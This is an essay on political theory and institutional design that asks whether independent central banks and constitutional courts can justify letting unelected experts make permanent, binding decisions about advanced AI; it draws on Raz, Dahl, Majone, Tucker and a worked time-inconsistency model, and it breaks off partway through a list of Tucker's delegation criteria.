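# Central banks and constitutional courts as precedents for expert authority over permanent AI commitments

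## Central banks, constitutional courts and permanent decisions about AI

An independent central bank sets a country's interest rates without taking orders from the government. A constitutional court can strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. Voters do not usually elect the members of either, and those members normally stay in office when a government loses an election. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have argued for decades over what could make such power acceptable in a democracy. They mostly propose the same few conditions: a limited mandate (the goal, powers and limits that a legislature or constitution gives a body), office-holders whom politicians can eventually replace but cannot dismiss for an unwelcome decision, a lawful way to take the power back, published reasons, and good results.

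Advanced AI might let people make some decisions about values, rights or institutions that bind all later generations. One proposal is to give those decisions to independent experts, modeled on central bankers and constitutional judges. How far the model applies depends on what central banks and constitutional courts do and on what it means to call them legitimate.

### What the two institutions do

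Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to fight inflation and support employment, which Fed officials call its "dual mandate." The Fed works mainly through the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. Other borrowing costs tend to follow it. When the Fed raises rates to fight inflation, households and firms borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly (Rugaber, 2026, *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*).

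Interest-rate decisions are routine, but they change what people pay on loans, and elected politicians often have reasons to want a different outcome. On 28 October 2026, the Fed's rate-setting committee left its target range at 3¾ to 4 percent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), employment was in good shape, inflation had been above the 2 percent goal for nearly six years, and the committee wanted more information before moving again. Two members dissented in favor of an immediate quarter-point rise. In September the committee had voted 12–0 to raise the range, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Rugaber notes that this was the first rise in three years and went against President Donald Trump's demands for cuts. The October meeting fell six days before midterm elections in which the cost of living was a leading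 issue.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has two Senates of eight justices each. The court says it acts only upon application, so it cannot start a case itself. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises a recent case about triage, the choice of whom to treat when intensive care runs short. People with severe disabilities had feared during the COVID-19 pandemic that doctors would pass them over, and in 2021 the court ruled that the legislature had a duty to protect them. In December 2022, lawmakers responded by requiring doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and by forbidding them to take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

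Medical workers then challenged the rule as an interference with how they practise their profession. In an order published on 4 November 2025, the court agreed and declared the rule void, with two of the eight justices dissenting. It found nothing in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, that gave the federation power over triage, and the Basic Law leaves to the states every legislative power it does not give to the federation. The court therefore did not decide whether the rule's content was constitutional or wise. The states may still pass similar rules if they respect the 2021 decision.

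A few months later the same court enforced the boundary against a state. Baden-Württemberg had passed a law obliging academics to republish their work, and on 24 March 2026 the court held that the state had no power to do so. iRights.info's *Federal Constitutional Court* puts the length of the proceedings at 12 years. The official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2026), declares the provision void and gives the ruling the force of law. Disputes like this are much of the reason such courts exist. *Constitutional Courts* (Stone Sweet, 2012) calls it an old truism that federalism needs an umpire. The German model gives one specialised court a monopoly on striking down statutes, whereas in the United States any judge may find a statute unconstitutional and the Supreme Court has the last word because it is the highest court of appeal.

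### Non-majoritarian institutions

Political scientists class both central banks and constitutional courts as non-majoritarian institutions. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define these as governmental entities that hold and exercise some specialised public authority, separate from that of other institutions, and are "neither directly elected by the people, nor directly managed by elected officials". A department that answers to a minister does not qualify, however expert its staff, because elected officials manage it.

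The category of non-majoritarian institutions is large. In *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, Bovens and Schillemans (2020) include audit offices, ombudsmen, food-safety agencies and competition authorities. They also cite an incomplete inventory of almost 500 independent regulators in almost 100 countries; 85 percent of these regulators dated from the 1990s or 2000s. The degree of independence also varies. A body may decide its cases freely and still depend on the government for its budget and legal framework.

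Central banks are at the powerful end of this range. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, said that within its mandate the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Markets calmed at once, and Bovens and Schillemans judge the remark decisive in saving the euro. From 2015 the bank bought bonds and other assets worth well over a trillion euros. Few elected politicians in Europe could have made such a promise or been believed if they had.

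### Legitimacy as acceptance and as a right to rule

People use "legitimate" in two senses, and switching between them leads to mistakes in arguments about unelected power. In the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when people believe in it and are therefore willing to obey. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when it has a right to rule, or at least a justification for its power, whatever people believe. A poll that finds high trust in a court measures acceptance, but it doesn't show whether the judges should have their power.

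The gap between the two senses widens when a decision is meant to be permanent. Only people alive now can accept it, and most of the people it would bind have not been born. If the decision also shapes what later generations value, their approval will be partly a result of the decision, which makes it weak evidence that anyone had the right to decide.

Joseph Raz's account of the right to rule seems especially favorable to experts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an authority is normally justified if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. Monetary policy fits this account reasonably well, because most people have reason to want stable prices, few can work out the right interest rate, and a competent committee will probably come closer. The account is much less useful where people disagree about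 which reasons apply to them, as is often the case in disagreements over ultimate values.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf also distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the governed taking part in decisions, so that policies follow their preferences, while output legitimacy comes from policies that solve their common problems. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) places independent courts and central banks in the output tradition. In that tradition, some institutions are shielded from both tyrannical majorities and self-serving rulers, which are seen as equally dangerous. Bovens and Schillemans agree that unelected bodies lack input legitimacy. These bodies can point to fair and lawful procedure, but they rely mostly on the quality of their results.

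Two of Scharpf's qualifications matter a great deal for any plan to make permanent decisions. He holds that success on one dimension cannot fully make up for failure on another, so a body that gets good results still faces some questions about consent. He also holds that higher stakes require stronger justification, so a policy that cuts into life, liberty, property or deeply held moral convictions needs more support than one that leaves nearly everybody a little better off. A choice of values for all later generations must be among the decisions that need the most justification. An unelected body defends itself mainly by its results, and the results of such a choice may take centuries to appear.

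### Advising, deciding under a rule, and setting the rule

Calls for "expert authority" over AI can mean very different amounts of power. An expert body may only advise, leaving elected politicians free to ignore it. It may also make decisions within a rule that others have set, enforce such a rule, or set the rule itself.

Expert advice to governments is common and raises few worries. An OECD inventory that Bovens and Schillemans cite found permanent, independent advisory bodies in every participating country, from six in Peru to fifty each in Lithuania and Sweden. Germany's constitutional judges once gave advice too. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's account of its history, they delivered an opinion on a tax law at the Federal President's request in November 1951 and two more before this advisory role ended in 1956.

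Central banks and constitutional courts are important because they have the power to decide under rules that others wrote. The Fed's committee chooses the interest rate, but Congress chose the purposes the rate must serve. The judges in the triage case applied a division of powers set out in the Basic Law. Scharpf describes a general pattern in which judicial review restrains majorities but does not let judges legislate, and the laws that make central banks independent normally also specify their purposes and means. Because others wrote the rules, outsiders can ask whether a bank or court has kept to them. Applicants in Germany argued that the European Central Bank's pandemic bond-buying programme exceeded the bank's powers. As the Federal Constitutional Court's *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP)* (2026) explains, the court dismissed the challenges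 because the applicants had not dealt adequately with the reasoned views of the German government and parliament.

Setting the rule means choosing the goal, and democracies generally keep that choice for elected politicians or the makers of constitutions. But experts sometimes make part of the choice themselves. The Fed's committee, for example, adopted 2 percent as its reading of "stable prices". Constitutional judges go further, as Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who largely invented the modern constitutional court, predicted. In 1928 he argued that constitutional judges should be "negative legislators", who annul laws but do not make them, and that the distinction would hold only if the judges had no open-ended rights to enforce. He thought a charter of rights would turn them into supreme legislators. Almost every modern constitution has given them one. Stone Sweet concludes that events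 proved Kelsen right, and that any court which protects rights effectively also makes law.

The triage litigation partly supports this. In 2021 the court went further than annulling a law and told the legislature that it had to act, but lawmakers wrote the rule that followed. Scharpf points out that when judges do legislate, political majorities or supermajorities can generally overturn the result. There is no sharp line between deciding under a rule and setting one, but a body that fills gaps in a text others can amend still has considerably less power than one that writes the text and closes it to amendment.

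### What a permanent commitment could be

A permanent commitment is a decision about values, rights or institutions that is meant to bind all later generations and that advanced AI might be able to enforce. Constitutions are already designed to last, but they depend on people to carry them out, and people die, change their minds or stop complying. AI systems that followed fixed instructions could in principle do some of this work, though how long they could keep doing it is uncertain.

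AI systems' values could carry over from one model to the next. A developer trains a model to follow certain principles, then uses it to write and grade training material for the next model. If models came to do most of this work, each generation would judge its successor by the standards it had received. A single early choice, such as how much animal suffering matters or whether to obey a government that has cancelled elections, could then persist without anyone reconsidering it.

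The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space but does not settle how to share the resources people extract there. A later agreement might divide them by country, equally among everyone alive at the time, or by who arrives first. Automated probes could carry out the division so far away that renegotiating it would be barely practical, since light takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

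Suppose that states agree never to build AI systems that can redesign themselves without human approval, forbid any amendment of the agreement, and leave enforcement to monitoring systems that control the supply of advanced chips. The ban might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also be based on an early misunderstanding of the technology, in which case nobody could lawfully lift it.

A central bank can reverse an interest rate decision. The committee that held rates in October 2026 could change them in December, but dismissing the people who made a permanent commitment about AI would not undo it.

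### Why people turn to experts, and to these precedents

The case for expert authority rests on knowledge and incentives. Whether a training method will preserve a given value through many generations of models is a technical question, and most elected politicians are generalists. Later generations have no vote, and a government in office has a strong incentive to write its own advantage into any arrangement that will outlast it, as does a company that leads the field. A body with secure tenure and no election to win might take a longer view.

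Central banks are a precedent for keeping commitments over time. Governments made them independent largely to make a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because the promiser has given up the easy means of breaking it. Constitutional courts are the natural precedent for protecting people who lack votes and for keeping faith with a text over generations. They are also widespread. Stone Sweet counted 106 national constitutions written since 1985, and found that all contained a charter of rights and all but five set up some way of enforcing it against ordinary laws.

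Knowing how to preserve a value is a different skill from knowing which value deserves it, and the argument from knowledge covers only the first. Independence also doesn't remove self-interest. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect bodies that receive delegated power to develop interests of their own, including an interest in what they sincerely believe is the best policy. The precedents are therefore strongest for a body that would advise on a permanent commitment, or guard one that the public had chosen by other means. A body that chose the commitment itself would be taking the role that Congress had in creating the Fed and that the Basic Law's drafters had in creating the German court.

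## Why elected governments give power away

Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four common reasons why elected governments give some of their power to people they cannot direct: to make their promises believable, to gain technical knowledge, to avoid the work of keeping detailed rules up to date, and to escape blame for unpopular policies. These reasons often overlap, and they explain delegation better than they justify it. For example, a finance minister may want an independent central bank so that someone else takes the blame for high interest rates, but that gives voters no reason to want one.

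The case for expert authority over AI starts from technical knowledge, and so did the older explanations of why governments delegate.

### Experts can advise without deciding

Giandomenico Majone, the political scientist whose writings started much of the European debate on delegation, argued in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998) that the need for expertise does not fully explain why elected politicians delegate decisions. The older explanation was that politicians lack the knowledge to design policies in detail or adapt them as conditions change, so they leave the work to specialists. Majone pointed out that elected politicians write very detailed tax rules themselves. Ministries and parliamentary committees also employ experts and hire consultants, so a legislature can get expert help without giving up the decision.

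Majone found some merit in two other explanations. Legislators save effort when they delegate in broad terms, because agreement gets harder once a bill spells out who will pay and who will benefit. Delegating also lets them hide their responsibility for what follows. But a broad delegation makes the result less certain, so cautious legislators should prefer a narrow one. Politicians have always wanted to save effort and avoid blame, so neither motive explains why European governments rarely delegated to independent bodies in the past and did so often by the 1990s.

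Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, rejects the argument from expertise more quickly. In *Unelected Power* (2018), a lecture that shares its title with his book, he calls expertise "necessary but not sufficient". His essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), explains that expertise is not enough because an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to politicians.

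Politicians may well ignore expert advice, as a defender of expert power might point out, but the reason they ignore it matters. If they don't understand it, clearer advice or better staff would help. If they understand it and still have reasons to do something else, the problem is their incentives, and the argument for taking the decision away from them no longer rests on what experts know.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

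Expertise also does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor at a dinner party may know exactly what the other guests should eat, and they would be wise to listen to her, but she has no right to order for them.

Estlund objects to rule by experts even though he accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people are better at finding them. He argues that political authority needs a justification that a wide range of reasonable people could accept, and such people will disagree about who the wise are. Even giving extra votes to the educated fails this test, because people can reasonably suspect that the educated share biases nobody has yet identified.

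He does allow for authority without actual consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who takes charge of the rescue can give passengers a duty to obey, because refusing would be wrong. An AI emergency might give someone authority in the same way. But the attendant's authority comes from the emergency and presumably ends with it, so the example is a poor basis for a permanent decision.

The political scientist Robert Dahl considered rule by the wise, which he called guardianship, democracy's most serious rival. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he traced the idea back to Plato. A guardian would have to know which ends are worth pursuing, want to pursue them, and know how to reach them. Technical training helps only with the means. Dahl had made this point in a 1985 book on nuclear weapons. Specialists can estimate what a warhead would destroy, but they can't determine from their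 training how much risk of war a country should accept to deter an attack. Dahl also doubted that people with unchecked power would keep using it for everyone else's good.

Dahl defined guardians as rulers to whom people have given up the final say. People who hand a task to experts but can take the power back still govern themselves. This was his answer to the common argument that everyone already defers to experts, as patients do to doctors, since patients can refuse the treatment or find another doctor. By this standard most central banks are not guardians. Dahl called courts with the last word on fundamental rights "quasi guardians", and he thought that the more they decided, the less they left to citizens and legislatures. A body able to make an AI commitment that nobody could revise would be a guardian in Dahl's sense, even if it met only once and then disbanded.

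Joseph Raz gave the best defence of expert authority, partly because he argued that authorities exist to serve the people who obey them, not that experts are superior people with a claim to rule. He called this the service conception. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he added that an authority should base its instructions on the reasons those people already have, and that the instructions should then replace those reasons in their deliberation. If a pharmacist works out the right dose of a drug, but the patient treats the instruction as one more consideration and adjusts the dose by guesswork, most of the benefit is lost. This is an argument against limiting experts to an advisory role, since people who reconsider every piece of advice may do worse than people who follow it.

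Raz's account has limits, several of which he identified himself. A government's authority varies with the person and the subject, so an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to it on drug safety. People should also make some choices for themselves, even if they would choose worse than an authority would. The choice of a spouse is one example, and a community's choice of its basic values may be another.

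Permanent decisions raise a further difficulty because an expert's advantage may not last. A committee in 2030 might understand AI better than anyone else alive, but people in 2130 will probably know things it did not. Once they can judge better than the committee did, its expertise no longer gives them a reason to obey its decisions.

Raz's account also does little to show why experts should make decisions rather than advise the elected politicians who make them. A minister who follows good advice serves the public just as well as a committee that acts on its own knowledge. The argument for letting experts decide requires a case in which the minister has the right information, wants what the public wants, and still does worse than an independent body would.

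### A promise that a well-meaning government breaks

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described such cases in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. Once the houses exist, defences are worth their cost and the government builds them. People foresee this and ignore the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce is no longer the best to carry out once people have relied on it.

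Kydland and Prescott applied the idea to inflation as well, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed that application in 1983. A simple version needs only a few symbols. Let π be inflation, and let x be surprise inflation, meaning actual inflation minus the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than expected, labour costs firms less than they had planned for, so they hire more workers and produce more. People would like output to be k points higher than it is when inflation holds no surprise, perhaps because taxes discourage some work. They also dislike inflation. Society's loss is

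L = ½π² + ½w(x − k)²

where w is the weight that people put on output relative to inflation. Take w = 0.5 and k = 4.

If the government promises zero inflation, people believe the promise, and the government keeps it, then π and x are both zero and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 16 = 4. All of that loss comes from the extra output that people want and do not get.

Once wages are fixed on the expectation of zero inflation, x equals π and the loss is ½π² + ¼(π − 4)². The loss is smallest, at 2.67, when inflation is 1.33. Breaking the promise therefore makes people better off by their own standards, so a government that cares only about their welfare will break it.

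But people can work this out too. If they expect inflation of 1.33, the government's best choice rises to 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it rises to 1.93. The best choice is always a third of the sum of expected inflation and 4, so expectations and results match only when inflation is 2. At that point there is no surprise, so output is no higher than it would have been under the promise, but society still has the inflation and its loss is 6.

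| Who chooses inflation, and what people expect | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a promise that people believe | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Government breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Government chooses freely and people know it | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Conservative central banker (w = 0.1) chooses freely | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.08 |

The government in this model knows exactly how the economy works and shares the public's preferences, so more expertise would not help it. It does badly because it cannot bind itself. The model therefore supports independence even for a fully informed government, which the argument from expertise cannot do.

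A government might still keep its promise to protect its reputation, as Barro and Gordon also showed. In the example, breaking the promise gains 1.33 this year. If people then expect inflation of 2 for the following year, society loses 6 that year instead of 4. A government that gives next year's loss more than two-thirds of the weight it gives this year's will therefore keep its promise. A government that expects to lose the next election and cares only about its time in office may give next year much less weight than that.

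In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government instead appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the public does, and then not interfere. A banker whose weight on output is w = 0.1 is much less tempted to create surprise inflation. People know this, so they expect inflation of 0.4 and get it. Measured with society's weight of 0.5, the loss is 4.08, only slightly more than the loss under a perfectly kept promise.

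In the simple model, a banker who cared nothing about output would do even better, with inflation at zero and the loss at 4. But Rogoff pointed out that economies also suffer shocks after workers and firms have agreed on wages, and argued that a good central bank should cushion them. If a shock is equally likely to raise or lower output by 3 points, society's average loss is 7.5 when the government chooses inflation, 6.25 when the banker ignores output entirely, and 5.98 when the banker gives output a weight of 0.1. Some flexibility is therefore worth having even when the arrangement exists to keep a promise. A commitment that ruled out any response to later events would resemble the banker who ignores output, and it would do worse the larger the shocks were.

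### Doubts about the model

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, has argued on both sides. In 1991 he wrote that institutions should solve time-inconsistency problems. In a 2017 exchange that Tucker reproduces, he said the argument had lost its force because the main problem had become too little inflation. That objection no longer applies, at least in the United States, where inflation has since spent years above the Fed's goal. Summers also raised an objection that does not depend on the inflation rate. Central banks increasingly deal with exchange rates, credit allocation and cooperation with governments' tax and spending policy, which are closer to the decisions that democracies leave to politicians.

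Tucker replies that the commitment problem is wider than a bias towards inflation. If politicians had controlled monetary policy after the 2008 financial crisis, they would have found it hard to provide enough stimulus, because low interest rates hurt savers and savers tend to vote. If they had tried, he adds, people would not have trusted them to refrain from inflating away the government's debt.

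Writing for the Cato Institute in 2020, Tucker criticised the work inspired by Kydland and Prescott for assuming that people will stick to a rule without explaining why they would. Rogoff's answer was to find someone with unusual preferences. Tucker relies instead on reputation, arguing that central bankers will pursue the goal the legislature set if they care more about the esteem of the public and their peers than about short-term popularity or their next job. This can work only where people honour public servants for keeping to their task and can see the results within a career or soon after it. A permanent AI commitment could not supply such results.

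Delegation may also just replace one promise with another. A government that cannot credibly promise low inflation can promise not to interfere with the central bank, but people have to believe that promise too. As *Reconsidering the Independence of the European Central Bank* (2017) points out, before the euro a simple majority of the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, could have changed the country's central bank law. The commitment was still credible to the extent that changing the law was slow, public and politically damaging.

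In the Economics Observatory's *Do we need a new constitution for central banking?*, Tucker bases his preferred argument for independent central banks on the principle that only an elected assembly may set taxes, rather than on the inflation model. A president who controlled the printing press could pay for projects by creating money, and the resulting inflation would work as a tax that no assembly had approved. The gold standard once prevented this, but it caused job losses that modern electorates would not accept. An independent central bank now prevents it instead, protecting the assembly from the executive. The argument is strong but specific to money. An AI body could use it only if it too stopped one branch of government from taking another's powers.

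### Commitment beyond monetary policy

The commitment problem arises in many fields. Majone uses the example of electricity and water companies. A company that has built a power station cannot move it elsewhere, so politicians who want to please voters can hold prices below the company's costs. Investors foresee this and do not build. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty US states moved utility regulation from cities to state commissions, and some economic historians think they did so because investors would not trust the cities.

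Governments also need credibility with one another. If several countries agree to impose heavy fines on polluters, each will be tempted to go easy on its own firms, and the others will find this hard to detect. Majone thinks this is why members of the European Union gave the European Commission, the EU's executive body, more power over the environment than the single market required. A government can sometimes force its own citizens to comply with a policy they don't believe will last, but it can't force foreign states to comply.

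In Majone's view, democracy itself makes long-term promises hard to believe, because elected politicians hold power only for a time and cannot bind their successors. These same limits protect citizens from bad rulers. The problem would be acute in an agreement between rival states to limit dangerous AI systems, because every party would be tempted to defect once the others had complied. An independent inspectorate might help for the reasons Majone gives.

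That inspectorate would enforce a goal that the parties had already accepted. The inflation model likewise assumes that people agree on what counts as a loss and how much weight to give each part of it. It also assumes that those who live under the commitment gain from it. By giving up the chance of surprise inflation, they reduce their loss from 6 to 4. A later generation that rejects an AI commitment might be giving in to a similar temptation. It might equally have learned something or come to hold different values, and the model does not show that such people would benefit from being bound.

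Tucker also excludes large choices about distribution and basic values from delegation, because most of government has trouble making credible promises and the argument could otherwise justify handing nearly everything to independent agencies. In a review of *Unelected Power*, the political philosopher Jens van 't Klooster (2019) argues that Tucker's account is too restrictive. He doubts that credible commitment is the only good reason for creating an independent agency, and suggests reading Tucker's conditions as sufficient for legitimate delegation without treating each one as necessary. This seems logically right, but anyone who wants to delegate on other grounds still has to say what those grounds are.

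### Agents and fiduciaries

Political scientists usually describe delegation in terms of a principal, who hands over a power, and an agent, who exercises it under the principal's control. The agent may want something different from the principal, and the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent does is called agency loss. Principals try to reduce it by choosing agents carefully, watching them and correcting them. Control also takes resources, and an agent who has to ask permission for everything saves the principal very little work. Majone adds a problem that companies do not face when they hire staff. Elected politicians can transfer their powers to an unelected body, but not the legitimacy they got from being elected.

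This framework suits a government that delegates to save time, but not one that delegates to make a promise credible. When the aim is to save time, the best agent does exactly what the government would have done if it had the time. But a central banker who shared all the government's preferences and obeyed all its wishes would produce inflation of 2 and a loss of 6, just as the government would. Every control that brings the banker back into line with the government therefore restores the problem that the appointment was supposed to solve.

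Majone built his theory on this difference, which gives *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) its title. Under the logic of efficiency, the delegate is an agent and the principal should stay in control, whereas under the logic of credibility, the delegate is a fiduciary, or trustee. In private law, a person who sets up a trust gives property to a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary under the terms of the trust deed. That person normally cannot change the trustee's instructions later. In Majone's political version, governments give up what he calls political property rights, and the trustee often gains power over the governments that created it. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (2001), Majone argues that this fiduciary principle should be central to how such institutions are governed.

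The same body can be a trustee in some of its work and closer to an agent in the rest. Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe the EU's Court of Justice as a trustee when it interprets the EU treaties, because its rulings bind the member states, which can escape them only by changing the treaties. When the court interprets an ordinary EU regulation, it acts more like an agent, because the EU's lawmakers can correct its interpretation with a new regulation. The European Commission is likewise a trustee when it enforces the treaties' competition rules, and closer to an agent when it applies ordinary legislation. Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that nobody has worked out exactly where an agent becomes a trustee.

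Majone (2000) warned that the growing influence of party politics and the European Parliament over the Commission was weakening its ability to make credible commitments, and recommended giving more power to independent European agencies. Many people would consider a stronger role for an elected parliament an improvement, but if Majone is right, it can also make commitments less credible.

Fabio Franchino tested the theory on 601 provisions of EU secondary legislation, the rules that EU institutions make under the treaties (Franchino 2002). He devised a way to tell whether each provision delegated power to the Commission for efficiency or for credibility, then looked at the legal constraints attached to those powers. If credibility requires a free hand, the provisions that delegate for credibility should carry fewer constraints. In general, constraints were instead more common where credibility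 was the motive. However, constraints that made it easier for national authorities to control the Commission were more likely to accompany delegation for efficiency, which fits Majone's theory.

One plausible explanation is that governments that want to make a believable promise avoid controlling the delegate themselves but bind it with other rules, just as a trust deed constrains a trustee. The test may also be somewhat unfair to Majone, since it covers only secondary legislation and his clearest examples of trustees get their powers from the treaties. Even so, the results are evidence against any simple claim that credibility requires unrestricted power. For an AI body, they suggest asking who could use a given constraint and for what purpose, since a duty to follow a published procedure need not give a government any influence over the outcome.

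### Courts as insurance

Delegation to constitutional courts is harder to explain, because the politicians who create them are limiting their own power to make law. Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar who studied new constitutional courts in Asia, explains their choice as a kind of insurance. As Stone Sweet summarises the theory, a party that might lose the next election has good reason to want a strong court, since the court will protect it while its opponents govern, but a party that expects to dominate politics has little reason to want one.

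Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court takes 10 points of benefit from the governing party and gives the opposition 15. A party that expects to govern 80 percent of the time would lose an average of 8 points from its time in government and gain 3 from its time in opposition, so it would rather have no court. If two parties each expect to govern half the time, each would lose 5 and gain 7.5, so uncertainty about who will win lets both agree to a court.

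The theory also fits some cases where a dominant party did create a court. Such a party often wanted to strengthen a system that favoured it, as in Gaullist France in 1958, so the court at first helped the rulers. Egypt's authoritarian government maintained a constitutional court in the 1980s and 1990s for a different reason, to convince foreign investors that their property was safe. This motive is closer to Majone's logic of credibility than to insurance between parties.

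Tucker gives a similar explanation of central bank independence, based on party interests. A Labour government made the Bank of England independent in 1997, although the usual account is that conservative parties grant independence because their supporters in finance dislike inflation. Tucker suggests that parties of the right may prefer to leave monetary policy with politicians if they expect the left to manage it badly and lose elections over it. The left then has more to gain from giving the power away. He thinks independence lasts only if it benefits the public generally, for instance by lowering the extra interest that lenders charge to cover the risk of inflation.

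Insurance explains why rivals agree to be bound, but it protects only those who take part in the bargain. Parties negotiating a constitution can expect to be in power at some times and out of it at others, so each has some reason to protect whoever loses. Companies and governments negotiating over advanced AI might reason the same way while they are unsure who will lead. But one that expected to stay ahead permanently would have as little reason to accept a strong court as a party sure of winning every election. People not yet born cannot take part in the negotiations, so a bargain made for insurance need not protect them.

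### From agents to guardians

The founders of a constitution also need a court for a practical reason. Stone Sweet describes negotiations in which the left wants social rights and the right wants strong property rights. The two sides settle by including most of what each asked for and saying little about what happens when two rights conflict. This vagueness makes agreement possible and leaves judges to resolve the conflicts, which gives the court much of its power.

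Stone Sweet measures that power by what he and Thatcher call a zone of discretion, which is the sum of a body's powers minus the means others have to control it or reverse its decisions. This zone is unusually large for constitutional courts. A legislature that dislikes how ordinary judges read a statute can amend the statute, but a constitution is much harder to change. Constitutional courts also have no permanent principal. The founders lose their special authority once the constitution takes effect, and the judges then act in the name of the people, whom Stone Sweet calls a fictitious entity because the people as a whole never meet to supervise anyone.

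He therefore classes constitutional courts as trustees. They can go further than any grant of authority would seem to allow. In 1971, for example, France's constitutional court read into the constitution a set of rights that its framers had expressly wanted to leave out.

Tucker reserves the term "guardian" for courts of this kind. The fourth chapter of his book ranks public bodies from simple agents, through trustees, to guardians. Military commanders rank near the bottom. They owe politicians frank advice, but an elected leader may dismiss them or overrule them even on operational details. A central bank that takes orders from the finance ministry, as most did from the 1930s to the 1980s, is in much the same position. Agencies with partial protection rank a little higher. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has some independence from the president,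 but Congress sets its budget every year and can use that power to influence it.

An independent central bank is a trustee. The legislature sets its goal and can change it, but nobody may dictate the bank's individual decisions. Judges who apply ordinary statutes are trustees in the same sense. Tucker calls judges guardians when they enforce a constitution that an ordinary majority cannot amend. Stone Sweet uses a single term for central banks and constitutional courts, which emphasizes that both are protected from the later wishes of those who gave them power. Tucker's separate category identifies bodies that legislators cannot correct just by passing a new law.

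How independent a body is should depend on why the government delegates to it. A government that only wants to save time needs an agent, while one that wants people to believe its promise has a case for a trustee. Tucker complains that in practice the degree of protection US agencies have rarely follows from principle and mostly reflects the balance of political forces when Congress created them.

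## Majone's and Tucker's conditions, and the limits of a mandate

Majone and Tucker both wanted legislatures to use principles to decide how much protection an unelected body should have. Majone worked mainly on how to design such a body so that outsiders can hold it to account. Tucker starts with tests for whether a legislature should create an independent body at all. Both emphasize the mandate, because nobody can judge how well a body has done its job unless that job has been defined.

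### Majone's six design variables

Majone took the regulators of the 1990s as evidence that a regulator need not become less accountable as it becomes more independent. American regulatory commissions were fairly independent of the president, yet Congress and the courts made them follow strict procedures and defend their rules in detail. Britain's new utility regulators were less independent, because ministers kept many of the important powers, yet these regulators faced little organised supervision by Parliament and only weak review by the courts. The first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, which policed water pollution, allegedly resigned because a minister wanted lenient treatment for a textile firm near the minister's own constituency. Such pressure reduces a regulator's independence without making anyone accountable for the result.

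These few cases show that independence and accountability can go together, though not that they usually do. Majone thought the outcome depended on six things that politicians decide when they set up a body, a list he drew from Murray Horn's work on public administration:

1. How much of the decision the politicians hand over, from none of it to all of it.
2. Whether a single head, a commission or the industry itself runs the body, and how its leaders get their jobs.
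3. Which procedures the body must follow, such as giving reasons or hearing from the people affected.
4. Which procedure politicians must follow if they want to overrule it.
5. Where its money comes from, and on what terms its officials work.
6. How others check its work afterwards, through legislative oversight, the budget process, the courts, complaints and peer review.

Politicians can adjust these separately. For example, they might give a body full control over its decisions and a secure income, but require it to publish its reasons and face review in court. Franchino's data on EU law suggest that governments often do something similar.

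Majone also thought the body's task should be narrow, because people can judge results only against a specific objective. A competition authority can defend its record if its task is to decide whether mergers would harm competition. That would be much harder if it also had to protect jobs, favour poorer regions and build up national industries, because almost any decision would serve one of those aims.

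Even a narrow task can have wide effects. A pollution rule may close factories, and blocking a merger may weaken an industry that the government wants to build up. When such side effects are large, somebody has to weigh one value against another, and Majone reserved that choice for elected politicians. He expected them to overrule the independent body openly, by a procedure known in advance. Tucker tries to prevent the problem by not giving the body such decisions in the first place.

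### Tucker's criteria and precepts

Tucker's Principles for Delegation apply to agencies that are insulated from the day-to-day politics of both the executive and the legislature. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz reprinted them in 2018 in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*. Under the principles, a legislature should create such an agency only after wide public debate, and only if seven conditions hold:

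1. The legislature can specify the goal. Inflation of 2 percent a year on a named price index would qualify. Tucker's examples of vagueness include the US Federal Communications Commission's duty to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity".
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Hardly anyone campaigns for more financial crises, whereas voters are deeply divided over environmental policy.
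3. Politicians would have trouble committing credibly to a settled policy. They may let a stock market boom run on, for instance, because it pleases voters and makes credit easier to get.
4. There is good reason to expect the policy instruments to work, and experts outside the agency can assess how it uses them. Central banks know much more about changing short-term interest rates than about newer tools for restraining risk across the whole financial system.
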